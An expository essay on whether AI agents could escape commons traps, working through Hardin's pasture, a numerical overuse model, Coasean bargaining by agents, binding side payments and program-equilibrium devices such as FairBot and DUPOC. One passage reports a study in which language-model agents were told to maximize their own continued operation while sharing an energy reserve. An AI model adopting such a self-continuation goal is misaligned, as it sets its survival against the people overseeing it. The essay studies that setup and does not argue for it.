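# Whether AI agents could escape commons traps through bargaining, commitment and institutions

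## Why shared resources get overused, and what an escape requires

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is lost to the others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and oil fields are the usual examples. A public good such as a radio broadcast is different, because one more listener leaves no less for everyone else. When many users draw on a common-pool resource without coordination, they often take more than is good for them as a group. They are in a commons trap, where each user's best choice is to take more, although all would be better off if all took less.

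Most research on commons traps concerns people, but AI agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps, raise the same problem. Optimists think these agents could avoid the trap because they can negotiate easily, show one another their programs, bind themselves in advance, and run rules and monitoring with little effort. Skeptics answer that these methods fail when agents cannot verify one another, when there are many agents, or when the resource runs down faster than they can agree.

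### Hardin's pasture

The best-known account of the trap is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). It describes a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add one more animal. He keeps the whole gain from the animal, which Hardin put at nearly +1. The extra grazing does damage of about −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. So he keeps adding animals. The other herdsmen reason the same way, and overgrazing ruins the pasture.

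Hardin took the scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd and applied it to population growth. He thought appeals to conscience would fail because people who heed them lose out to people who don't. In his view, the remaining options were private property for resources that someone can fence, and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" for the rest.

The damage that falls on the other herdsmen is an externality, a cost or benefit that one agent's action puts on others without payment. Economists found the same problem in fisheries in the 1950s. In their models, as Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues (2002) recount in *The Drama of the Commons*, each fisher counts his own costs but ignores those he puts on the rest, so the fleet fishes well past the point of greatest profit. Dietz and colleagues also spell out the assumptions behind Hardin's argument: users care only about themselves,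 and they lack communication, trust and the ability to make binding agreements. Optimists about AI agents can accept the assumption of selfishness, but they dispute the others.

### The trap in numbers

Suppose that *n* agents share a resource and simultaneously decide how many units to take. Each unit is worth 120 minus the total number taken, so a unit is worth 110 if the agents take 10 in total and 20 if they take 100. A server that slows down with every request behaves roughly like this. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter of lecture notes on game theory, contains the same model with fractions of the resource instead of units.

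The group does best when total use is 60. If the total is *X*, the joint value is *X*(120 − *X*), which is zero when *X* is 0 or 120 and peaks halfway between. At the peak, each unit is worth 60 and the joint value is 3,600. This total is best for the users, but not necessarily for others. The lecture notes apply nearly identical algebra to firms that choose how much to produce, where joint restraint amounts to a cartel and customers pay higher prices.

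If the other agents take *T* units in total, a single agent that takes *x* gets *x*(120 − *T* − *x*). By the same reasoning, this peaks at *x* = (120 − *T*)/2, so the agent does best by taking half of what the others leave.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no single agent can gain by changing only its own. In this game that means every agent takes half of what the others leave. The rest follows in a few steps:

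1. Rearranging *x* = (120 − *T*)/2 gives *x* = 120 − *T* − *x*. Since *T* + *x* is the total, each agent's take equals 120 minus the total.
2. That figure is the same for every agent, so all of them take the same amount and the total is *nx*.
3. Then *x* = 120 − *nx*, which gives *x* = 120/(*n* + 1).
4. A unit is worth 120 minus the total, which is also 120/(*n* + 1). Each agent therefore gets 14,400/(*n* + 1)², and the joint value is 14,400*n*/(*n* + 1)².

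| Agents | Each takes in equilibrium | Total taken | Each gets in equilibrium | Each gets if all hold back | Joint value in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 400 | 720 | 2,000 |
| 10 | about 10.9 | about 109 | about 119 | 360 | about 1,190 |
| 100 | about 1.2 | about 119 | about 1.4 | 36 | about 141 |

Two agents lose only a ninth of the best total they could achieve together, so they might not bother to negotiate. With a hundred agents, almost all of that total is lost, and each agent would be about 25 times better off if they all held back.

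With ten agents, full restraint means that each takes 6 units and gets 360. If nine of them hold to this and the tenth cheats, the nine take 54 units, which leaves 66, and the cheat does best by taking half of that, 33. The total rises to 87, each unit is worth 33, and the cheat gets 33 × 33 = 1,089. The other nine drop to 198 each. With no agreement, each agent gets about 119 (the no-agreement payoff).

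A single extra unit also shows the externality. If all agents start at full restraint and one takes 7 units instead of 6, the value of every unit falls by 1, to 59. That agent now gets 7 × 59 = 413, a gain of 53. The other agents hold 54 units between them, so they lose 54, and the group as a whole loses 1.

This example reflects some modeling choices. It lets a unit's value fall below zero, as when a server is so congested that sending a request is worse than not sending one. The lecture notes stop the value at zero, which adds some very bad equilibria. If ten agents each take 13⅓ units, every unit is worthless, and no agent can do better by changing only its own take, because the other nine already take 120, enough to keep the value at zero. In the example, what agents take now also has no effect on how much is available later. *The nature of common pool resource problems*, a paper from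 the research group of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, separates the problem of dividing a given yield from the problem of keeping the resource productive over time. The formula above covers only the first problem, so a fish stock that shrinks when people overfish it needs a different model.

### What AI agents might share

Compute is the most immediate candidate for a shared resource that AI agents could overuse. In a test environment from *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), five agents that handle images, text, video, code and voice share one server. Each does its own job better with more compute, but once their combined requests pass a threshold, a throttling rule cuts every agent's allocation. The damage comes all at once, rather than building up unit by unit as in the example above.

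Bandwidth and energy raise similar problems. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists drones that overload a relay, electric vehicles that overload charging slots and autonomous cars that overload an intersection. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses a single model for compute, energy and bandwidth, in which agents that cannot communicate repeatedly decide whether to request one unit from a fixed capacity. With other resources, what one agent takes affects how much is left for later agents. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents built on large language models draw on an energy reserve that refills at a limited rate.

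Beyond computing infrastructure, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect advanced agents to move into energy management and transport networks. Agents could also spoil a commons by adding something harmful to it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) gives the carbon footprint of running AI agents as an example of an externality. Human attention is probably another commons that agents could spoil this way. Hardin already counted advertising among the problems of the commons, and an agent can send someone an offer or a request for approval with almost no effort, though each one takes a little of that person's time.

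### When there is no trap to escape

In *The nature of common pool resource problems*, a shared resource counts as a trap only if the users' choices lead to a result that is worse for them than it could be, and a better coordinated alternative is feasible, with benefits that exceed its costs, including the cost of governing it. If demand is low, several users can draw on the same resource for years without trouble. The paper distinguishes this from a "resolved" dilemma, where there was a real trap and the users found strategies or rules that got them out. The two can look alike from outside, since a server that never overloads might have well-behaved users or just a lot of spare capacity.

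With AI agents, the trap may also be absent because the agents share a goal. Suppose each agent in the example cares only about the joint value. If the others take *T*, its best choice is 60 − *T*, which brings the total to 60, and no agent has a reason to exceed that. But if ten agents each expect the others to take nothing, each will take 60. A simple schedule solves this, and no agent gains by breaking it. Hammond and colleagues call a failure between agents with the same goal miscoordination. They call a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals conflict, so the commons trap is a case of conflict.

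Which case applies depends more on whom the agents work for than on how similar they are. The four agents in each run by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues came from the same model family, but they had separate goals because the researchers told each one to maximize its own continued operation. Ownership is probably a better guide. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have. In some, one organization governs every agent. In others, several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, or the agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A company whose agents overload its own server can solve the problem by setting quotas, but overuse is harder to prevent when the agents belong to different organizations.

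Agents may also care somewhat about the group. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) shows that, in this same commons game, players will not settle on the social optimum even if any multiple of the group's total payoff, however large, is added to each player's own. The theorem only rules out reaching the optimum exactly, and agents can still come close. If each of the ten agents in the example adds the joint value, at full weight, to its own payoff, the equilibrium condition becomes (120 − *X* − *x*) + (120 − 2*X*) = 0. With *X* = 10*x*, each agent takes 240/31, or about 7.7 units. The joint value is then about 3,297, against 1,190 for purely selfish agents, so partial concern for the group removes most of the loss in this example, though not the trap itself.

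### What an escape requires

Suppose ten agents have separate goals and stand to get 119 each. To get 360 instead, they must find a deal, have a reason to keep it, and include everyone who matters in it.

*Finding a deal.* An agreement would raise the ten agents' combined total from 1,190 to 3,600, a gain of about 2,410. Six units each is an obvious split if the agents are all alike, but it is less obvious if one of them serves a hospital, was there first, or claims a greater need that nobody can check. Many divisions would leave every agent with more than the 119 it gets without a deal, and each agent prefers a different one.

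Agents need a reason to keep the deal. Once it is in place, an agent that cheats by taking 33 units gets 1,089 instead of 360. A selfish agent will therefore sign and then cheat, unless a penalty or the others' response lowers its payoff by at least 729.

A deal needs to include only the agents that could take enough to undo it. If the ten keep their deal and an eleventh agent that never signed it arrives, the newcomer's best choice is to take 30 units. This earns it 900 and cuts each member's payoff from 360 to 180. An outsider that can take only one unit lowers each member's payoff by just 6, so the members can ignore it.

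The optimists' three devices correspond to these requirements, though not one to one. Bargaining is mainly a way of finding a deal. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient outcome, but his argument assumes that something holds them to the agreement. Commitment gives agents a reason to keep a deal. An agent that can bind itself, or can promise restraint on condition that the others are bound too, gives up the chance at 1,089 and can show that it has. Hammond and colleagues count difficulties with credible commitment and trust among their seven risk factors, because they can block gains that every party would have shared. But agents that can commit must still choose which deal to commit to.

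Institutions, meaning standing rules with someone to monitor and enforce them, also give agents a reason to keep a deal, and they can provide a settled procedure for finding one. They also deal most directly with the eleventh agent, since rules can fix who may use the resource and on what terms. Ostrom found many communities of users that had written and enforced such rules themselves. Bargaining can deal with an outsider too, by paying it to hold back, but this gives other outsiders a reason to turn up. Keeping users out of a common-pool resource is hard by definition, so whichever method the agents use, an agreement among the present users may not cover everyone for long.

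## The optimistic case for bargaining: AI agents that make deals cheap

If the users of a shared resource could find one another, agree on terms and enforce them for free, they would have good reason to stop overusing it. People often fail to make such deals because the work takes time and money. Optimists about bargaining think AI agents could do most of it quickly and cheaply.

### Coase's argument

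The idea comes from Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which argued that harms such as factory smoke are reciprocal. Economists of his time usually treated smoke as something the factory did to its neighbors, and they favored making the owner pay damages, taxing the smoke or moving the factory. In one of Coase's examples, a London doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen, then found that noise from the machinery kept him from examining patients. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but hurt the confectioner, so Coase thought the decision should depend on which loss was larger.

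The court sided with the doctor. Coase argued that the ruling did not have to determine whether the machinery kept running. If the machinery earned the confectioner more than it cost the doctor, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor would have paid him to stop, provided the noise cost the doctor more than the machinery earned.

In Coase's best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighboring farmer's land and destroy crops worth $1 a ton. Two steers destroy 3 tons a year and three destroy 6, so the third steer costs the farmer $3. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he pays that $3 and keeps the third steer only if it earns him more. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money if he keeps the steer. The rancher therefore keeps the same number of cattle under either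 rule.

The argument works only if someone has first settled who holds which rights, since otherwise there is nothing to trade. Bargaining must also have no transaction costs.

It is easy to assume that both conditions hold for two agents in the running example. Without a deal, each takes 40 units and gets 1,600. If agent A cuts back to 39 units, the value of a unit rises from 40 to 41. A then gets 39 × 41 = 1,599, a loss of 1, while agent B gets 40 × 41 = 1,640, a gain of 40. Any payment from B to A between 1 and 40 makes both better off. They can keep making such deals until total use falls to the efficient 60, when an even split gives each 1,800.

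The starting rights change who gets what, but not how much the agents take in total. The table below assumes that the agents split the gain from any deal evenly. In the second row, A has the right to take its units first. Without a deal, A takes 60 units, B takes half of the remaining 60, and each unit is worth 30.

| Starting rights | A and B get without a deal | Total taken after a deal | A and B get after a deal |
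|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can exclude the other | 1,600 and 1,600 | 60 | 1,800 and 1,800 |
| A takes first | 1,800 and 900 | 60 | 2,250 and 1,350 |
| A owns the resource | 3,600 and 0 | 60 (no deal needed) | 3,600 and 0 |

In the first row, a deal is worth 400 to the two agents together. If finding each other, negotiating and enforcing the terms costs them more than that, they won't make the deal. Economists call these transaction costs. Many everyday harms, such as a few minutes of noise or exhaust, do so little damage that almost any transaction cost would exceed the value of a deal.

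### Krier's proposal

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could cut these costs enough to make Coasean bargaining practical. He imagines that each person has an agent that negotiates for them based on detailed preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not Sundays, or being willing to pay slightly more for clean electricity at off-peak hours. Krier suggests that work costing $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies in computing, though he doesn't present measurements.

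His clearest example is a delivery truck that might drive down a street where a child has asthma:

1. The family's agent broadcasts a price for driving onto the street, which is high because of the child.
2. The truck's agent sees the price while planning its route. It compares the "clean air fee" that it would owe the family and their neighbors with the cost of going another way.
3. If the detour is cheaper, the truck takes it. Otherwise it uses the street and pays.
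4. Krier suggests automated escrow, where a third party holds the money until the terms are met, and reputation systems that would make it costly to break agreements. If the company still refuses to pay, the residents need a court.

Suppose the fees come to $2. The truck will take the street if the detour costs $3 and go around if it costs $1, whereas a ban on diesel trucks would force the detour in both cases. The price can also change with the situation. If a neighbor in labor needs the fastest route to the hospital, the residents' agents can drop their prices to zero or even pay her to use the street.

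A fee of this kind could also get the ten agents in the running example out of their trap. When they all hold back, an extra unit taken by one agent costs the other nine 54. Suppose each agent must therefore pay the others a total of 54 for every unit it takes. If the others take *T* units, an agent that takes *x* now gets *x*(120 − *T* − *x*) − 54*x*, plus the fees it receives, which do not depend on its own take. Without those fees, this equals *x*(66 − *T* − *x*), so the agent does best by taking half of 66 − *T*. When all ten do this, each takes 66/11 = 6 units, the efficient amount. Each pays 324 in fees and receives 324 from the others, so it ends up with 360.

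The fee has to be set correctly, though. If the agents exaggerate the harm and push the fee up to 100, each takes fewer than 2 units and the joint value drops to about 1,850. That is still more than the 1,190 they would get with no agreement, but it wastes almost half of what the resource could provide.

Krier expects people to exaggerate their demands. In his example, a developer wants to put up an ugly building and needs the consent of every homeowner nearby, so one of them could hold out for an absurd sum. He proposes a voluntary bargaining club in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly, because an inflated figure can make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price if it goes through. This works only if no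 member can raise the common price by inflating their own figure.

Krier adds a charge on inflated claims, modeled on a tax associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners state what their property is worth to them and regularly pay a percentage of that figure. At a rate of 1%, a homeowner who claimed $10 million to block the building would owe $100,000 a year. Krier would also make any group that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose from the veto, such as tenants who face higher rents. Agents would work out the losses and handle the payments.

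Agents could help large groups bargain too. Krier imagines a factory proposing to increase its emissions, and the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming one price for accepting the pollution. Today the residents might never organize, because each has little at stake and organizing takes a lot of time and money. Krier proposes giving each person an equal vote on questions such as the character of a neighborhood, because he doesn't want money to settle everything.

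### What economists expect from agents in markets

Some economists also expect agents to make deals much cheaper but are less sure that everyone would benefit. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, point out that transaction costs come largely from tasks such as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. They expect capable agents to do all these tasks at very low cost.

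Agents might also bargain differently from people. Standard bargaining models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations at once and continue for longer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental.

They think agents could also make some existing market designs practical for the first time. One is deferred acceptance, a procedure that matches two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their own matches. Participants have to rank their options, which is tedious when there are thousands. An agent could produce the ranking from a description of what its owner wants. A similar approach might help divide a shared resource among users with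 different needs, since much of the difficulty is finding out what everyone wants.

Easy communication also creates problems. Once an agent can write a customized job application with almost no effort, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues expect similar congestion on websites, where agents generate traffic that the owners pay for. They point to Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, whose pay-per-crawl feature lets website owners charge agents for access. As with the clean-air fee, the owner charges for a cost that visitors used to impose for free.

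Another commenter on Krier's essay, published by the Cosmos Institute, argued that easier bargaining would create bottlenecks as people tried to do more of it, and that suppliers would often have better uses for their computing power than haggling with consumers.

Shahidi and colleagues also predict other frictions. Firms may find more elaborate ways to hide their true prices from agents that compare them. One person can also create many fake identities and have agents run them all. This would be a serious problem for Krier's coalitions, because someone with 500 fake residents could collect 500 payments or cast 500 votes. The proposed remedies, such as digital IDs and proof that each account belongs to a different human, would need wide adoption to work. Shahidi and colleagues treat the effect on welfare as an open empirical question.

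Another objection is that some friction is useful. A reader of Krier's essay noted that effort can show what a person wants or is able to do. A carefully written application used to suggest real interest in a job, but it is weak evidence of interest if an agent can send a thousand of them. The reader acknowledged that AI interviewers might match applicants to jobs better, so the overall effect could be positive or negative.

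The objection applies to shared resources too. If an agent can get extra server time just by calling its task urgent, every agent has a reason to do so. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for example by charging for each social media post. A charge would discourage frivolous claims of urgency, but it would favor agents with rich owners, because willingness to pay depends on wealth as well as need.

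### The limits Krier accepts

Krier doesn't think agents can settle who starts with which rights. The clean-air fee assumes that residents may charge for clean air. If truck operators had the right to drive anywhere, residents would have to pay them to stay away. Krier calls this choice constitutional and leaves it to existing law and democratic politics. He also concedes that starting rights can change more than who ends up richer, because people with little money may sell a right cheaply when they need cash. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Total use stays at 60 in every row of the table above only if neither effect is present.

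The state also has to enforce contracts. Escrow can secure a payment if the money is already there and the software can tell whether the parties kept their side of the deal, but Krier accepts that the system still needs a neutral court. One commenter worried that someone with a more powerful agent could cheat the payment system and then bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. Krier also notes that no outside authority can hold a government to a promise not to abuse its power. He hopes that public records and automated auditing would make abuse harder, though they would not remove the problem.

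Some harms have no workable price, and Krier gives the example of someone who intends to release a pathogen. Bargaining with that person would be pointless, and no payment could compensate for a catastrophe that threatens civilization. Krier would leave preventing such harms to the state, which would limit what agents may do or agree to. Bargaining would handle the many smaller conflicts within those limits.

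### How binding promises can backfire

Bargaining can lead to inefficient outcomes even when it is free, everyone knows everything relevant, and courts enforce every promise. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, analyzed games in which players first make binding offers to pay one another, depending on what everyone does, and then choose their actions. They found that these side payments do not always lead to efficient outcomes, because players can use promises to gain an advantage as well as to reward cooperation.

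Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) illustrate this in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* with a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other. If only the first driver swerves, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second swerves, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both swerve, they get nothing, and if neither does, they lose 10 each. The highest total is 3, reached when only the first driver swerves.

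The first driver can now promise to pay the second 20 if that outcome occurs. This makes swerving so expensive for the first driver that going straight becomes the better choice whatever the second does, so the second driver swerves. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1 and pays nothing, but the two drivers' total falls from 3 to 2.

*Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) recounts that, with two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives each player at least its "solo payoff", the amount that player could secure if it alone could make promises. This is because each player can cancel the other's promises. If B has promised to pay A under certain conditions, A can promise to return the same amount under the same conditions, which leaves only A's other promises in force.

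This condition causes trouble for two agents in the running example. Suppose A commits to taking 72 units by promising to pay B a ruinous sum if A takes any other amount. With 48 units left, B would normally take 24 and get 24 × 24 = 576. A offers B slightly more than 576 to take nothing. A's 72 units are then worth 48 each, or 3,456 in total, so A keeps about 2,880 after paying B.

B could do the same to A. But the resource yields at most 3,600, so the agents can't both get 2,880. Under any pair of fixed promises, at least one agent gets less than that, and it gains by canceling the other's promises and imposing its own terms. If the promises give each agent 1,800, for example, either one can gain this way. So if agents can make unlimited promises at the same moment, free contracts may leave even two of them without a stable deal.

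With three or more players, canceling another player's promise is much more expensive. Suppose B promises to pay a large sum, divided between A and C, if B departs from its chosen action. A can return its own share to B at no net cost, but to cancel the promise it would also have to cover C's share. Players can therefore lock themselves into their actions, and any equilibrium of the original game in which nobody randomizes can remain an equilibrium.

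That helps if the original game has an efficient equilibrium, but the commons example doesn't have one. If all ten agents bind themselves to their equilibrium amounts with large enough penalties, no single agent can gain by changing its promises. The agents would then still be in the trap, even with free and perfectly enforceable contracts. They could make other promises, so this is a possible outcome and not a prediction.

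Different bargaining rules can lead to better outcomes. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* reports that the economists Ellingsen and Paltseva studied a more general form of contracting that always has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues consider a rule under which every player votes on the promises after seeing them, and a single refusal cancels them all. This would protect players from hostile promises, but the researchers consider it unrealistic because it lets anyone void other people's binding contracts.

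They propose making promises gradually instead. In each round, players can add only a small, capped amount to what they have promised, either as payments to others or as value they will destroy. Everyone sees the new promises and votes on whether to continue. If anyone refuses, the talks end and the players choose their actions with the promises made so far still in force. An agent that tries to gain an advantage can gain only a little before the others stop and return to the original equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues prove that, except in some degenerate cases, this procedure can support any division of the greatest possible total payoff that makes every player better off than in an equilibrium of the original game.

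The two agents in the running example can therefore reach 1,800 each. If one holds to 30 units, the other can cheat by taking 45 and getting 2,025, so each must stand to lose at least 225 if it cheats. Suppose the agents take whole units and promises are capped at 0.5 per round. One round of promises is then too small to move either agent away from 40 units when the other takes 40, because moving would lower its payoff by at least 1. The threat to return to 1,600 each therefore remains credible while the penalties build up. Reaching 225 takes 450 rounds, which would exhaust most human negotiators but might be quick for software.

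The theorem shows that good outcomes can hold, but Geffner and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee players will reach them. They suggest setting a default, such as an equal split, in case players can't agree on how to divide the gain.

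## The optimistic case for commitment: agents that can read each other's programs

A bargain usually needs an outside enforcer, such as a court or an escrow service. Software agents that can read one another's programs before they act may have another option. Each can promise to hold back if the others do, and the others can check that promise in its code. Optimists about commitment think this could get agents out of a commons trap without payments or courts.

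### Submitting programs instead of actions

The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a commons trap for two players. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a simple version in an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Each player can keep $1 or give the other player $3. Whatever the other player does, keeping the dollar (defecting) earns $1 more than giving (cooperating). Two selfish players therefore end up with $1 each, although they could have had $3 if both had given.

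In a program game, two players each submit a computer program that acts for them. Each program receives the text of the other program as input, then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004.

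Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." (A program can access its own text through a standard programming trick called quining.) The programs match, so both cooperate and each player gets $3. If one player switches to any other program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch.

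Defecting would still give a player a higher payoff if the other player's action were fixed. But a player can no longer defect without changing its program, and the other program reacts to that change. Two authors had already found this solution in the 1980s, according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

With AI agents, this could happen literally. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide on donations and publishes the system's source code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that the programs could even be prompts that people write and language models interpret.

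### The program for ten agents

The ten agents in the running example can use a similar program: "If all the others run this program, take 6 units. Otherwise, take 120/11 units (about 10.9)." When all ten submit it, each takes 6 units and gets 360.

Suppose one agent submits a different program so that it can take more. The other nine programs detect the mismatch and take about 10.9 units each. The deviator's best choice is to take the same amount, which gives it the no-agreement payoff of about 119. Cheating therefore leaves it 241 worse off than cooperating, whereas it would have gained 729 if the other nine had held to 6 units regardless.

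The punishment also hurts the other nine, who drop to 119 too. But taking 10.9 units is their best choice when everyone else does the same, which makes the threat more believable than one that would require them to act against their own interest.

### The folk theorem

Programs of this kind can support many other outcomes, including terrible ones. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, a result that a wide range of outcomes can be held in equilibrium once agents can condition on one another. In the version that Cooper and colleagues give, a program equilibrium can produce a set of payoffs if and only if the payoffs meet two conditions:

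- *Feasible.* The players can produce these payoffs through some combination of choices, including choices that each player randomizes independently.
- *Individually rational.* Each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the lowest amount that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

The programs carry out the agreed actions if everyone submits the expected code, and they punish anyone who submits something else. A player would never accept less than its minimax payoff, because it could get that much by responding optimally to the punishment.

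In the ten-agent example, the minimax payoff is zero, because the other nine can take enough to make every unit worthless. (The theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so suppose the agents take tenths of a unit, up to some limit.)

With such a harsh punishment available, the agents could get stuck on this program: "If all the others run this program, take 11.9 units. Otherwise, take 14." When all ten run it, they take 119 units in total, so each unit is worth 1 and each agent gets 11.9, a tenth of what it would get without any agreement. If one agent switches, the other nine take 126 units in total and leave it with nothing, so no agent switches.

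Lopsided outcomes can also be stable. One agent could take 51 units while the others take 1 each. The total is the efficient 60, but the favored agent gets a payoff of 3,060 and the others get 60 each, about half of what they would get without an agreement.

The original trap also remains an equilibrium, as it did with binding side payments, because the agents can all submit programs that take 10.9 units whatever the others' code contains. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, with two players, every Nash equilibrium in which neither randomizes is also a program equilibrium. Readable programs therefore make restraint possible, but the agents still have to settle on a good equilibrium, and each may want to commit first to a program that favors itself.

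The economist Ehud Kalai and three coauthors proved a related folk theorem in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010). They studied "commitment devices", which include contracts and pricing policies as well as software. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price uses such a device, because its price depends on what its competitors charge.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* how this model differs from Tennenholtz's. Kalai and his coauthors let players randomize when they choose a device, but the devices don't randomize. Players can also decide whether to make their devices readable. The ten-agent program gives them a reason to do so, because it can treat hidden code as a mismatch. An agent that hides its program would then get 119 instead of 360.

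### A single extra space

These programs are fragile because they depend on an exact match. Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break the arrangement, as would rewriting the rule as "If the programs differ, defect. Otherwise, cooperate", which means the same thing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a comment in the code, which doesn't affect what the program does.

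The problem is worse with ten agents. If nine submit the same text and the tenth accidentally adds a space, all ten detect a mismatch and drop to 119.

Agents that can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text. This is harder when different companies write their agents years apart and the agents do much more than share one resource. Programmers could also give each agent a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz and colleagues object that someone would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

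Checking for particular words is even less reliable. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for certain words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

Researchers have proposed two repairs. Both have the program ask what the other program will do, instead of how its author wrote it.

### Cooperating on the basis of proof

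Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and colleagues call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches every text of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if it finds one.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC, provided that the proof system proves only true statements. DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate too, so it defects against a program that always defects.

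When DUPOC meets a copy of itself, both programs cooperate, because of a result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem. This outcome is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require proving that the other can prove the same about it, and so on forever. If this regress made both proof searches fail, both programs would defect.

By Löb's theorem, if a proof system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. For two copies of DUPOC, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

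1. Let *P* be the statement "A and B both cooperate."
2. Suppose *P* has a proof. Then A can find a proof that B cooperates, so A cooperates. B can likewise find a proof that A cooperates, so B cooperates. Therefore *P* is true.
3. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the proof system can carry it out. It can therefore prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true."
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*.
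5. If the limit *k* is large enough, both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* has a proof, then *P* is true." Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can then prove that *L* has a proof, and combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*. The theorem assumes that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true, so *P* is true. This establishes "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true", which is *L*. So *L* has a proof, and *P* follows.

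*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, links Löb's theorem to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If *P* is a contradiction, Löb's theorem implies that a system able to prove its own consistency can also prove a contradiction.

The argument for DUPOC also works for the ten agents. Suppose each runs the program "take 6 units if there is a proof that the other nine will take 6, otherwise take about 10.9". If "all ten take 6" has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other nine will take 6, so all ten take 6. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the statement does have a proof, and so all ten take 6. If one agent plans to take more, the statement is false, so the others find no proof and take about 10.9.

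Agents no longer need identical code to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can do so even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, use different proof systems.

But the outcomes can be hard to predict. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than DUPOC because it cooperates by default. The explanation is the same five steps as above, with "cooperate" replaced by "defect".

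The outcome also depends on the search limit. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters (around 200,000 pages), it finds a proof and defects.

Barasz and colleagues see another flaw in FairBot. It cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could earn more by defecting. They propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, before cooperating, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against unconditional cooperators.

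A more practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Checking every text of up to a billion characters is infeasible, although Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for smarter search methods. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything useful about a program such as a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

### Cooperating on the basis of simulation

A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does. The obvious version, "run the other program against this one and copy its action", fails when two copies, A and B, meet. A runs B, which runs A, which runs B again, and neither ever produces an answer.

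Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with a small change. His program cooperates outright with some small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies of the program meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright. Each program back up the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate.

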